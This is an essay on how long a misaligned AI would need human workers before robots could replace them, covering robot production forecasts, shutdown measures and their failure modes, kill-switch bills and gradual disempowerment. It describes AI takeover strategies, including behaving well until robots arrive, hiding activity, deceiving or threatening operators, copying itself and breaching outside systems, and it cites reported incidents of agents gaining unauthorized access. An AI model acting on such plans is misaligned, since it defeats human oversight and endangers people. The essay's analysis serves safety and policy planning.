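Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots have been shipped. For the first half of 2026 alone, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates of 19,100, 22,000 and over 30,000, while Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) gives nearly 25,000. Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) describes a Chinese industry report with the highest figure, over 40,000. Part of the difference may come from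 what each source counts as a humanoid, since some models have two arms but roll on wheels.

Few of these machines do work that an AI would need. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) found that over 60 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting training data. About 19 percent were for service and guidance, for example in shops. Manufacturing accounted for 13 percent and warehouses for 5 percent. If those shares held for all 54,000, about 10,000 humanoids would be working in factories and warehouses. The third quarter did little to change this, because most of its growth came from robots that serve the public in parks and shops.

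Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, compare humanoids with other types of robot:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

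If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't expect this, because production is easy to double when it is only a few thousand robots, and most buyers so far have wanted them for research or publicity. Denain and Rivière trust the figure for four-legged robots more, since companies buy those to inspect and guard sites. Chinese manufacturers now charge over 90 percent less for four-legged robots than the American company Boston Dynamics, and the cheapest cost about $1,600.

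### How fast factories could make more

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and companies would pay almost anything for them. Wars have created similar demand for other products. American output of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the United States mobilized for the Second World War, and then grew 2.8-fold a year. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, but building that industry from almost nothing still took four years, with government funding. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar boost would let output of four-legged robots double every 5 to 8 months, and output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots double every 10 to 16 months.

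Robot makers would first need factories. In China, a company in a hurry can build one in 6 to 9 months, but in most Western countries it takes two years or more. Converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months. To make 10 million humanoids a year, the industry would need about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. It would take around 40,000 people to build those factories and another 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

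Most parts of a humanoid robot would not limit production, because other industries already use them in huge numbers. The main exception is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. At current output, the scarcest kinds would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if humanoid makers bought all of them. That is 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025 but only about eight times the production rate of late 2026, so production is getting closer to the limit. Suppliers can expand, since reducers don't require the extreme precision of chips. Denain and Rivière think reducer output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged.

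They then combine these limits in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Market forecasters expect far less. The research firm IDC (2026) predicts just over 510,000 a year by 2030, and Gizmochina's *Chinese robot company AGIBOT took 39% of the global humanoid market* (2026) reports a forecast of 2.6 million a year by 2035.

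The Epoch figures are based on production by ordinary engineers and factory workers, with no robots helping to build more robots and no superintelligent AI in charge. Either could speed up production. Without them, an AI would need tens of thousands of people to assemble millions of robots, and more people to make the parts.

### Counting the doublings

How long growth takes depends on how often the number of robots has to double. If there are n robots now, the AI needs N, and each doubling takes T years, the time is

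T × log₂(N / n),

where log₂ gives the number of doublings. Going from 54,000 humanoids to 10 million is a 185-fold increase, or about 7.5 doublings.

| Robots needed | Doublings from 54,000 | Doubling every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4.2 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 million | 7.5 | 3.8 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 100 million | 10.9 | 5.4 years | 10.9 years | 22 years |

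The doubling time affects how long the dependence could last much more than the disagreement about how many humanoids exist, which hardly matters. If the true number is twice as high, the AI needs one fewer doubling. If only the 10,000 in factories and warehouses count, it needs about 2.4 more.

The number of robots an AI would need depends on how much infrastructure it has to maintain. Cotra guessed that AI now relies on tens of millions of people. A robot that worked day and night could replace about three people on eight-hour shifts, so 7 million robots might do the work of 20 million people. Many of these would not be humanoids, and the 5 million industrial robots already in factories could do part of the work. An AI trying only to keep a few thousand chips running next to a dam might need a few dozen robots, which it could buy today. Its obstacle would be the limits of what robots can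 do, and later the supply of new chips.

The table leaves out wear, which is one of Lee's main worries. If production doubles every year and each robot lasts two years, a quarter of all the robots built so far will have worn out, which delays the AI by about five months. If each robot lasts only three months, 84 percent will have worn out, and the delay is about 2.7 years. Fragile robots would therefore slow a fast-growing population less than one might expect, but replacing them would use up many motors and reducers.

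### From directed workers to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call a rough research note, examines how short the doubling time could become. They expect AI to transform physical work in three stages, starting with better instructions for human workers, because these require no new machines.

In the first stage, an AI directs camera-wearing workers step by step, reorganizes whole factories and coordinates large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain by multiplying three factors:

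| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run companies | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken switch to physical work |

The product is 12, which they round to about 10. A summary of *The Industrial Explosion* puts this increase "within a few years".

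That seems too high. The best firms tend to employ the best workers, so the first two factors partly count the same advantage twice. Some of the top firms' lead also probably comes from better equipment, which an AI can't supply through an earpiece. And extra workers add little if they have no tools or electricity. But even a smaller gain would make an AI less dependent on people. If the first two factors were right, each worker would produce six times as much, and an AI that needed 20 million workers would need only about 3.3 million, even without any more robots.

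In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. A large collection of factories would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so the collection would grow without any single robot having to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the collection would take to double, assuming today's hardware and plentiful AI to control it.

Their first method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. If an industry's buildings and machines have the value K, and the industry adds value V each year, it needs roughly

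K / V

years to produce as much again. In 2022, American manufacturers added about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital, which gives a little over two years. The calculation ignores labor costs, but Davidson and Hadshar think factories would more than make up for these by running at night. They also expect AI management to make the factories two to four times as productive, which brings the doubling time down to about a year or less.

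The second method estimates how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker makes about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would earn $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that existing factories have spare capacity to build it. Once the industry had to build new factories very quickly, each robot would cost much more, so Davidson and Hadshar lengthen the estimate to between one and two years. They then halve it, assuming that AI also replaces the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of the price.

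Both methods rely on a large gain from AI control that nobody has measured. Without that gain, the first method gives about two years instead of one. The second also values a robot's work at a human wage, which would fall as robots became common. Davidson and Hadshar are cautious, and at one point conclude only that the doubling time would probably be a few years "rather than months or decades". Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was strong, whereas the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

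Binder reaches a figure similar to Forethought's from the input-output tables described earlier, using von Neumann's method for finding how fast an economy can grow if it reinvests what it makes. With 2017 American production methods and no human workers, output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take 20 months. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Binder was one of two people who suggested Forethought's first method.

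Energy could slow the later doublings. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold, and thinks that switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, a reader pointed out that a solar panel first has to generate as much energy as was used to make it. But these limits apply to an economy many times larger than today's, and an AI could replace its human workers long before the economy grew that large.

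Growth could also speed up as manufacturers learned from experience. In most industries Davidson and Hadshar looked at, output has to double between one and ten times before costs halve, and they expect robots to need one to five doublings. If robots cost half as much to make, the same factories can make them twice as fast. For example, if costs halve after every three doublings, the first three might take a year each, the next three six months each, and the three after that three months each. Nine doublings would then take five and a quarter years instead of nine. Davidson and Hadshar had no reliable data on robot costs, so this example is only an illustration.

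### A shortage of machines that make machines

Annual doubling assumes that the economy already makes the right things. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks how long it would take to reach that point. The American economy produces plenty of housing, health care and consumer goods but not much machinery or raw metal, and an economy can't double quickly if it lacks the machines to make more machines.

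Binder divides the economy into 71 sectors and computes the fastest way to expand them while people keep consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and metal production double within months, because they start out small compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity grows much more slowly, because the sector is already large and power plants are expensive. It takes 4.3 years to double if equipment runs for its current hours, or 2.4 years if everything runs day and night. Allowing about half a year for construction raises the 2.4 years to about four. The next doubling takes roughly two more years.

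Tearing down existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most, because people still use most of them and houses are of little use for building factories. Slow investment would add more time than this saves. If the economy reinvested only 30 percent of its output and construction took a year, the electricity supply would take almost seven years to double.

These are the fastest paths the model allows, calculated with perfect information, and real investors would make mistakes. But the model uses 2017 production methods throughout, and AI would probably find better ones. It also assumes that full automation arrives suddenly, although companies would already have built many robots and factories by then.

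For an AI that wants independence, the number of robots matters more than the supply of electricity, because it doesn't need to double the number of power plants to replace the people who run them. If equipment runs day and night, Binder's model has more than 20 million robots after about four years and hundreds of millions by the eighth. The model leaves out construction delays, so the real number would rise somewhat later. Still, 20 million robots might be enough to replace the tens of millions of people Cotra had in mind. If Binder is right, dependence could last as little as four or five years from when AI can do any job that a person can do remotely. If people still had to design better robot bodies at that point, that would add time.

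### Biological and molecular machines

All these estimates are about robots made of metal and plastic. Davidson and Hadshar's third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines build larger things. They expect it to come after robot factories, but Cotra thinks it could come first. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra imagined superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. The AI would then not need millions of robots, and people could not rely on robot production figures for warning.

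The best argument for this route is that such machines already exist in nature. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes kinesins, proteins that walk along fibers inside cells at up to 200 steps a second. Small organisms can also multiply quickly, with some bacteria doubling in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar use the fruit fly and rat figures to estimate the fastest possible growth, because bacteria may be too simple to build complicated machines. A reader of their note mentioned duckweed, a floating plant that lives on sunlight and can double in a day or two, as evidence that physics doesn't force solar power to grow slowly.

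But living things have a much easier task than an AI's machines would. A rat only has to make more rats, not computer chips or power lines. To support an AI, tiny machines would have to build those things, build other machines that could, or do the computing themselves in some new way. Cells are also limited by carrying their whole factory inside them. Every part has to work under the same conditions, so cells can't survive the heat that a steel furnace withstands.

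Lee compared the problem to flight. Airplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers are nowhere close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Living tissue repairs itself, and he suspected that matching it might take a different kind of technology and decades of work. Still, he thought that enough smart AI would probably find a way.

How long that would take depends on how much an AI could work out by thinking and how much it would have to learn from experiments. Cells grow at their own pace however fast the AI thinks, although the AI could run many experiments at once. It would also need laboratories and, at first, people to work in them, though far fewer than the AI production stack needs now. Cotra is right that it is hard to show this route is very unlikely, but nobody has a good way to estimate when it might succeed, and rat breeding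 rates don't provide one.

### Why Cotra and Lee are forty years apart

Cotra put the chance of self-sufficient AI within ten years, by either route, at more than 50 percent, and added that it could very well come sooner. Lee gave it a less than 10 percent chance of happening within twenty years and a 10 to 20 percent chance of never happening.

Lee said that once there was a working prototype with all the abilities expected of a human, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion affordable robots. Growing from a first batch of 1,000 to 100 million takes about 17 doublings, so the number of robots would have to double every 7 to 14 months, about as fast as Forethought and Binder expect. Lee also agreed that growth is quite predictable once manufacturers start scaling up a good product. Most of his fifty years must therefore pass before engineers have a working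 prototype.

Cotra thinks suitable robots may be nearly here, because she attributes the limits of current robots more to their software than to their bodies. She asked Lee whether they should extrapolate from production growth if everyone agreed that existing bodies were good enough and output was doubling every year. He answered that the robots would also have to be easy to repair.

Experience has made Lee wary of robots that look promising. Six years before the conversation, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still not everywhere, though he couldn't think of any major breakthrough they needed. He suspected that repairs, human helpers and thin profits had slowed their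 spread.

Starship's robots work but have still spread slowly. They are weaker evidence about robots that could run power plants or chip factories, where Cotra and Collier expected much larger profits. An AI could outbid companies for such robots only if it controlled enough money. Until it did, companies would buy robots for their own reasons, as Lee assumes.

The two also disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any human could invent radically new technology. If it could do so very quickly, it might solve the problem of robot hands and motors in a year, or find a way to do without robots. Lee expects practical obstacles to slow the AI down, as they slowed self-driving cars.

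Both said what would change their minds over the next two or three years, and some of the evidence is already in.

| What they would watch | Effect on the forecast | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose robot software stops improving | Cotra's moves later | The opposite has happened, with a steep rise in benchmark scores |
| Machines take over little more of the AI production stack | Cotra's moves later | Unclear, because nobody has mapped the stack in detail |
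| The number of humanoids takes off, even if they are not amazing | Lee's moves earlier | More than 38,000 in nine months, against 16,000 in all of 2025 |
| Humanoids become cheap and easy to repair | Lee's moves earlier | A child-sized model costs about $13,500, but low prices say little about repairs |
| Robotics advances quickly but companies make few humanoids | Lee grows more confident that people will stay essential | Not so far |

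Cotra also wanted to see how quickly robot hands were improving, and whether $100 million would be enough to build a great one.

The evidence so far favors Cotra. Lee called humanoid robots an early warning sign, and their numbers have grown quickly. But he meant robots that could take over a growing share of people's jobs, and most of the new ones entertain visitors or help researchers. The evidence against his forecast would be much stronger if the next 50,000 went mainly to factories and warehouses and stayed there.

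How long the dependence lasts also depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If the number of useful robots doubled every year from 54,000, it would reach 10 million by the middle of 2034. An AI that became capable of a takeover in 2030 would have to wait about four years for that many robots, while one that became capable in 2034 would hardly have to wait at all. Slowing AI development would give people more time to make AI safe, but if robot factories kept growing in the meantime, the AI that arrived would need people for a shorter time.

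## Whether people could use the dependence to stop an AI

However long AI needs people, that time protects them only if they use it to find and correct a misaligned system, which is the argument's fourth premise. They would have to notice the problem, be able to withdraw something the AI needs, agree to withdraw it, and cope with losing the AI. If any of these conditions fails, the AI keeps its workers and electricity until it can replace them.

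### Noticing the problem

A misaligned AI that is waiting for better robots could behave well until they arrive. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) warn that models may behave differently in tests than in use. They also found no consensus among governments and developers on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency, so people may not agree on what it means when something does look wrong.

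Developers can be slow to notice when their AIs break into other companies' systems. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in July 2026 operated on the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own security tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to outside companies. An AI trying to avoid notice would presumably be harder to catch. But a takeover would involve far more activity to notice than a test, and an AI that still needed people would have to pay, instruct or threaten many of them.

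People would also have to work out which AI was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players acting as the US president's security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to find out who was behind it. Even if people identify the AI correctly, they may not act. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we just pull the plug?* says that companies that saw AI systems planning to steal their own weights found reasons to dismiss each incident, for example that the AI was too incompetent to succeed. Some of those reasons may have been correct, but the same reasoning would also lead companies to dismiss a real attempt that failed.

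### Cutting off a single AI

Few of the things an AI needs are ones people could cut off to stop it quickly. A strike at the chip factories would take years to affect it, but losing electricity or cooling would stop it within minutes or hours. Most plans for stopping an AI therefore rely on switching off its computers or their power.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists six responses in order of severity and gives reasons why each might fail.

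| Response | Who acts | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for misbehavior | Developer or business customer | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
| Shut down the data center | Its operator | The operator refuses or doesn't respond, and a court order takes time |
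| Make network companies disconnect it | Network companies | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut off grid power | Utility or government | The site has backup power, or the AI runs abroad as well |

Even with six layers of defense, a capable AI could cause several to fail together. Colgan and colleagues point out that it might persuade or threaten the people who would order a shutdown, break into the systems that would carry out the order, or send its operators false reports so that they never saw a problem. The chance of all six layers failing could therefore be higher than one in a million, which is what it would be if each failed one time in ten, independently of the others.

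They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut an AI's power, and that if companies would not act voluntarily, the realistic option would be to go to court. This conclusion applies to a moderately dangerous system on computers that officials can identify, such as an agent that has broken into hospitals and utilities to extort money. In an undisputed emergency, officials might ignore the legal obstacles, but they would still have to find the AI. That could be difficult because running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so smaller and more numerous sites could run it.

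Whatever the law permits, backup power makes it harder to stop an AI by cutting off a data center's grid power. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running. American officials have already ordered data centers to use less grid power, to free up electricity for other customers. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that the Energy Department told data centers on the East Coast to use their own generators during a heatwave in July 2026. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reports that an emergency order in October allowed a power distributor to move large customers onto backup power if necessary. Data centers keep running under such orders, so the orders would not stop an AI.

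Cutting grid power will probably become less useful for stopping an AI. *Power First* (Vincent, 2026) reports that data center companies are starting to treat their own generators as permanent equipment rather than a backup. People could still cut off the generators' supply of diesel or gas. Technicians could also switch off the cooling pumps without affecting the neighbors' power. They would have to do this everywhere the AI was running, before it could copy itself somewhere else.

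### Stopping an AI that has spread around the world

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures the United States might take by itself, at short notice, against an AI that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity. Vermeer also led RAND's earlier study of extinction.

The most destructive is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging voltages in wires and electronics. The pulse is strong enough over an area of only about 100,000 square kilometers. To cover a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometers of land, the United States would need

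150,000,000 × 0.1 / 100,000 = 150 explosions,

with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. Even then, the chips might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centers may offer similar protection. The power grid is more exposed, so people might lose their electricity while a well-shielded AI kept running on its own. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

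Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. The easiest target may be the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. It relies on 13 root servers run by 12 operators, nine of them based in the United States. If all the root servers went down, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies expired. But a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Destroying physical connections would be more effective. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks connect, and important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than a thousand exchange points, plus satellites and private cables, so the AI might find another route.

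A shutdown would also only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and coordinate that work without the internet.

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI programs. Some would spread and use up computing power that the rogue AI needed, and others would hunt it down and delete it. He finds this more promising than the other measures but highly speculative, because a program strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might also escape human control. The hunters would have an important advantage because people could give them whole data centers, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power from many scattered devices.

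He concludes that none of the three measures is reliable and that governments should plan joint responses before a crisis. He assumes the AI can already function without human maintainers, so his judgment is harsher than it would be for an AI that still needed people. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centers, but says these would probably be better than a nuclear pulse whenever people knew where the AI was. The dependence would therefore be most useful early, while the AI ran in a few known places.

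### Agreeing to act

Somebody has to order a shutdown while the evidence is still in dispute, and an AI company that turns off its main model loses its main source of revenue. OpenAI has dealt with part of this problem by making a pause the default when staff are unsure. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that staff who receive an alert must now pause the agents' activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. This rule is much easier to accept for a few agents in a test than for a product that millions of people use at work.

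In July 2026, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to remain technically able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a loss of control, which the bill defines as a risky action that the developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). A separate bill from Moran would give developers seven days to report a serious incident.

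The definition would cover the July hacks but not an AI that behaved well while it waited. A developer's switch also cannot reach copies on computers the developer doesn't control. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI rather than on how to do it. Klaassen and Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) argues that even the decision is dangerously unclear, including what a switch would shut off and when using it would be justified. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) objects to kill switches altogether. One danger is that hackers, or a rogue AI, could use the switch to turn off systems people rely on.

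Public opinion may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies have also asked the federal government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. But a shutdown, unlike a pause in development, would take away AI that people already use. It would also have to work in every country where the AI could run. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore urges governments to prepare international agreements and build the ability to halt dangerous AI activities. It describes the risk as unacceptable on every other path it examines.

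### Gradual disempowerment

Governments and companies might also become less willing to protect people as they come to need them less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without any AI planning it. People influence institutions directly by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them indirectly, because an institution that needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. This indirect influence is easy to overlook because every modern society has had it. In the United States, for example, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century.

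Competition would gradually remove this protection. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that let AI decide faster, and a country that did the same would fall behind its rivals. Each step could make sense for whoever took it, and each AI could do what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens' work, and so have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would also have less need to listen, and it would lose much of its budget if it shut the AI down.

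They answer two objections to their argument. The first is that people might notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, but companies could use their profits from AI to influence laws and public opinion. The second is that institutions might keep one another in check, for instance if the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, but people would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on their work.

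These replies show only that the safeguards could fail. The tobacco industry's long campaign to influence governments and culture, one of the paper's own examples, worked for decades, but many governments eventually taxed and restricted smoking anyway. The evidence on oil is also mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make countries less democratic over time, and Norway has remained a democracy with a great deal of oil. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its workers.

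Retired people are another counterexample. They do little paid work but have a lot of political influence, because they have votes, savings and working relatives. People without jobs might keep their influence in the same way, as long as elections still decided who governed.

The claim that competition always punishes caution is also doubtful. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that companies and countries that limit the damage from AI accidents could overtake those that adopted AI first, because accidents reduce the benefits. This is a good reason to expect some caution about unreliable AI. But the risk of accidents gives companies little reason to keep human workers once machines make fewer mistakes, and no reason to avoid a misaligned AI that works well and causes no accidents.

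For the fourth premise, it is enough that governments and companies become more reluctant to switch AI off while it still needs people, even if the argument is wrong about the distant future. Their reluctance seems likely to grow in that period, because AI can take over office work well before robots can maintain power plants.

### Bearing the cost

Cutting off an AI's supplies also harms people, and the harm grows as they rely more on the AI. Other businesses use the same networks and often the same data centers. An abrupt drop in electricity use can also disrupt the grid, because power plants suddenly produce more than customers need. After more than 3 gigawatts of data center demand disappeared from the grid in Virginia, Owens (2026) called for reliability rules that cover how data centers behave, in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*. Operators would therefore need to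 coordinate a large shutdown with the grid, which takes time and gives the AI warning.

A simple comparison shows how much the cost matters. Let q be the probability that an AI is dangerous, e the probability that a shutdown would work, H the harm it would prevent, and K its cost. A shutdown is worth it if

q × e × H > K.

If q is 10 percent, e is 50 percent and K is $1 trillion, the harm has to exceed $20 trillion. If the economy comes to rely on AI so heavily that K rises to $10 trillion, the harm has to exceed $200 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year. The harm from extinction would easily exceed even that. But the people deciding would have to accept an immediate and certain loss to try to prevent a disaster that they thought had a 10 percent chance of being real.

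So the dependence is mutual, and it shifts over time. In the earlier example of a sector past Cotra's parity threshold, removing the people would cut output by 70 percent, but removing the AI would cut it by 80 percent. The workers could still stop the AI, but they would lose more output than it would. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason this could happen early. If people expect AI to take over a job, they stop training for it, so fewer of them could do the work if someone switched the AI off.

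K would be much smaller if people had to give up only one AI, because customers could move to a rival model, as most users of GPT-4o eventually had to. Switching helps only if the rival is trustworthy, and people who had just discovered that one model was deceiving them would have good reason to doubt others trained in the same way. Preparation could also reduce K. Somani and colleagues recommend regular emergency exercises, and a hospital that had practiced working without AI for a week would lose less in a real shutdown.

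### Keeping people necessary on purpose

If AI will need people less while people need AI more, one response is to slow both changes. Lee's physicalism is partly a proposal to do this, and other proposals go further.

| Proposal | Main cost | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Manual overrides and isolated control systems | Extra equipment and staff on site | Owners of power plants, factories and pipelines, or their regulators |
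| Caution about self-driving cars and military drones | More road deaths if the cars are safer than human drivers, and weaker armed forces | Governments, including military rivals |
| Limits on humanoid robots | Lost production, and people keep doing dangerous jobs | Every major robot-making country, above all China |
| Human staff at critical sites | Wages, and sometimes slower work | Site owners, or lawmakers |
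| A regular count of the people AI needs | Surveys, and disclosure of business secrets | AI companies and their suppliers |

All but the last would have to overcome the race to automate that Cotra predicts in Planned Obsolescence. She doubts that regulation or habit would delay this race for long. A company that kept its workers would risk losing business to one that replaced them.

Manual overrides have the best record. In his essay for Understanding AI, Lee mentions a 2015 cyberattack that cut off power to about 200,000 Ukrainians. Utility workers restored it within hours by bypassing the computers. Overrides make people less dependent on AI, so a shutdown would do less harm, though they don't make AI need people. They are also fairly compatible with Cotra's forecast, since a company can automate a plant and still keep the manual controls, but it would have to keep paying people who know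 how to use them.

Isolating control systems helps, but attacks can still get through. The computer worm that slowed Iran's uranium enrichment, another of Lee's examples, probably arrived on a USB stick, because the plant's computers had no internet connection. Isolation also can't protect a plant from a misaligned AI that its owner has installed to run it. But utilities need these defenses against ordinary hackers anyway. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that if people could stop a superintelligent AI from doing harm, they would also be protected from criminals and governments that used an obedient one.

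Lee suggests that people may eventually want to limit the number of self-driving cars if nobody can secure them against hacking. For weapons, he wants human operators to keep control, and he welcomes the US military's public commitment in 2022 not to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons. That promise was easy to make, because few generals wanted to give up the decision. Keeping human control of drones is harder, because a human operator slows them down and needs a radio link that the enemy can jam.

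Limits on humanoid robots would restrict the automation of installation, maintenance and repair, the work that other machines do worst. But manufacturers could avoid a narrow rule by building two-armed robots with wheels instead of legs. If the number of robots doubles every year, a one-time cut of half would delay an AI by only one year. Slowing the growth so that each doubling takes two years would double the time an AI had to wait for any given number of robots. A country that accepted such a limit would fall behind any that refused, so the limit would probably require a treaty.

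Workers have a reason to support requirements for human staff. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, for example, have a contract that bars fully automated terminals. But a legal requirement wouldn't make AI depend on workers whom machines could replace. If machines could run a nuclear plant, its human operators would be useful mainly because they could notice something strange and switch the plant off. They could do that only if they understood the equipment and the switch didn't run through the AI's software.

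Counting the people AI needs would not slow automation, so Cotra's objection hardly applies to it. The count would show how much time is left. If the number fell from 20 million to 2 million in three years, governments would know they had to act before the dependence disappeared. AI companies might resist, since the count would reveal which suppliers they relied on and how many jobs they were cutting. The count could also help a misaligned AI by showing it which workers it still had to replace.

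People could also make an AI depend on them to renew a license for its chips, and robots would not remove that need. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that stop working without valid authorization. All countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate to adopt the mechanism, and engineers would have to make it much harder to bypass than today's versions. Chips already in use would keep running without a license for years. An AI could also avoid the requirement by forging the authorization or making its own chips, but chip-making may be the last part of the AI production stack that it could take over.

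## How the dependence changes the chance of catastrophe

A misaligned AI that still needs people could try to take over at once, which may catch them unprepared but may also fail and reveal the danger. Or it could behave well until machines can replace people, which gives them time to find it.

### What an AI would gain or lose by acting early

Carlsmith reduces this decision to a comparison between an AI's best "rogue" option (its best plan for gaining power its developers did not mean it to have) and its best alternative. He compares the AI to an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50 percent chance of getting away with it. If she does, she will have $10 million but will have to live abroad under a false name. If she doesn't, the police may catch her. Her decision also depends on how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and on how happy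 she is in her job.

Let q be an AI's chance of success, G the value it places on success (minus anything it dislikes about getting there), F the value it places on failure, and W the value of its best alternative. Going rogue then makes sense if

q × G + (1 − q) × F > W.

Needing people affects each part of this comparison.

| Part of the choice | Effect of needing people |
|---|---|
| Value of success (G) | Falls if the takeover kills or drives away the workers |
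| Chance of success (q) | Falls, because people can still withhold work, electricity and parts |
| Value of failure (F) | Stays low, because people would probably shut the AI down |
| Best alternative (W) | Rises if the AI expects to need fewer people later |

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's essay, points out that you might like to receive a peaceful, flourishing kingdom as a gift, but not if you had to destroy it with nuclear weapons first. Similarly, an AI that killed the power plant operators it needed would damage what it was trying to gain.

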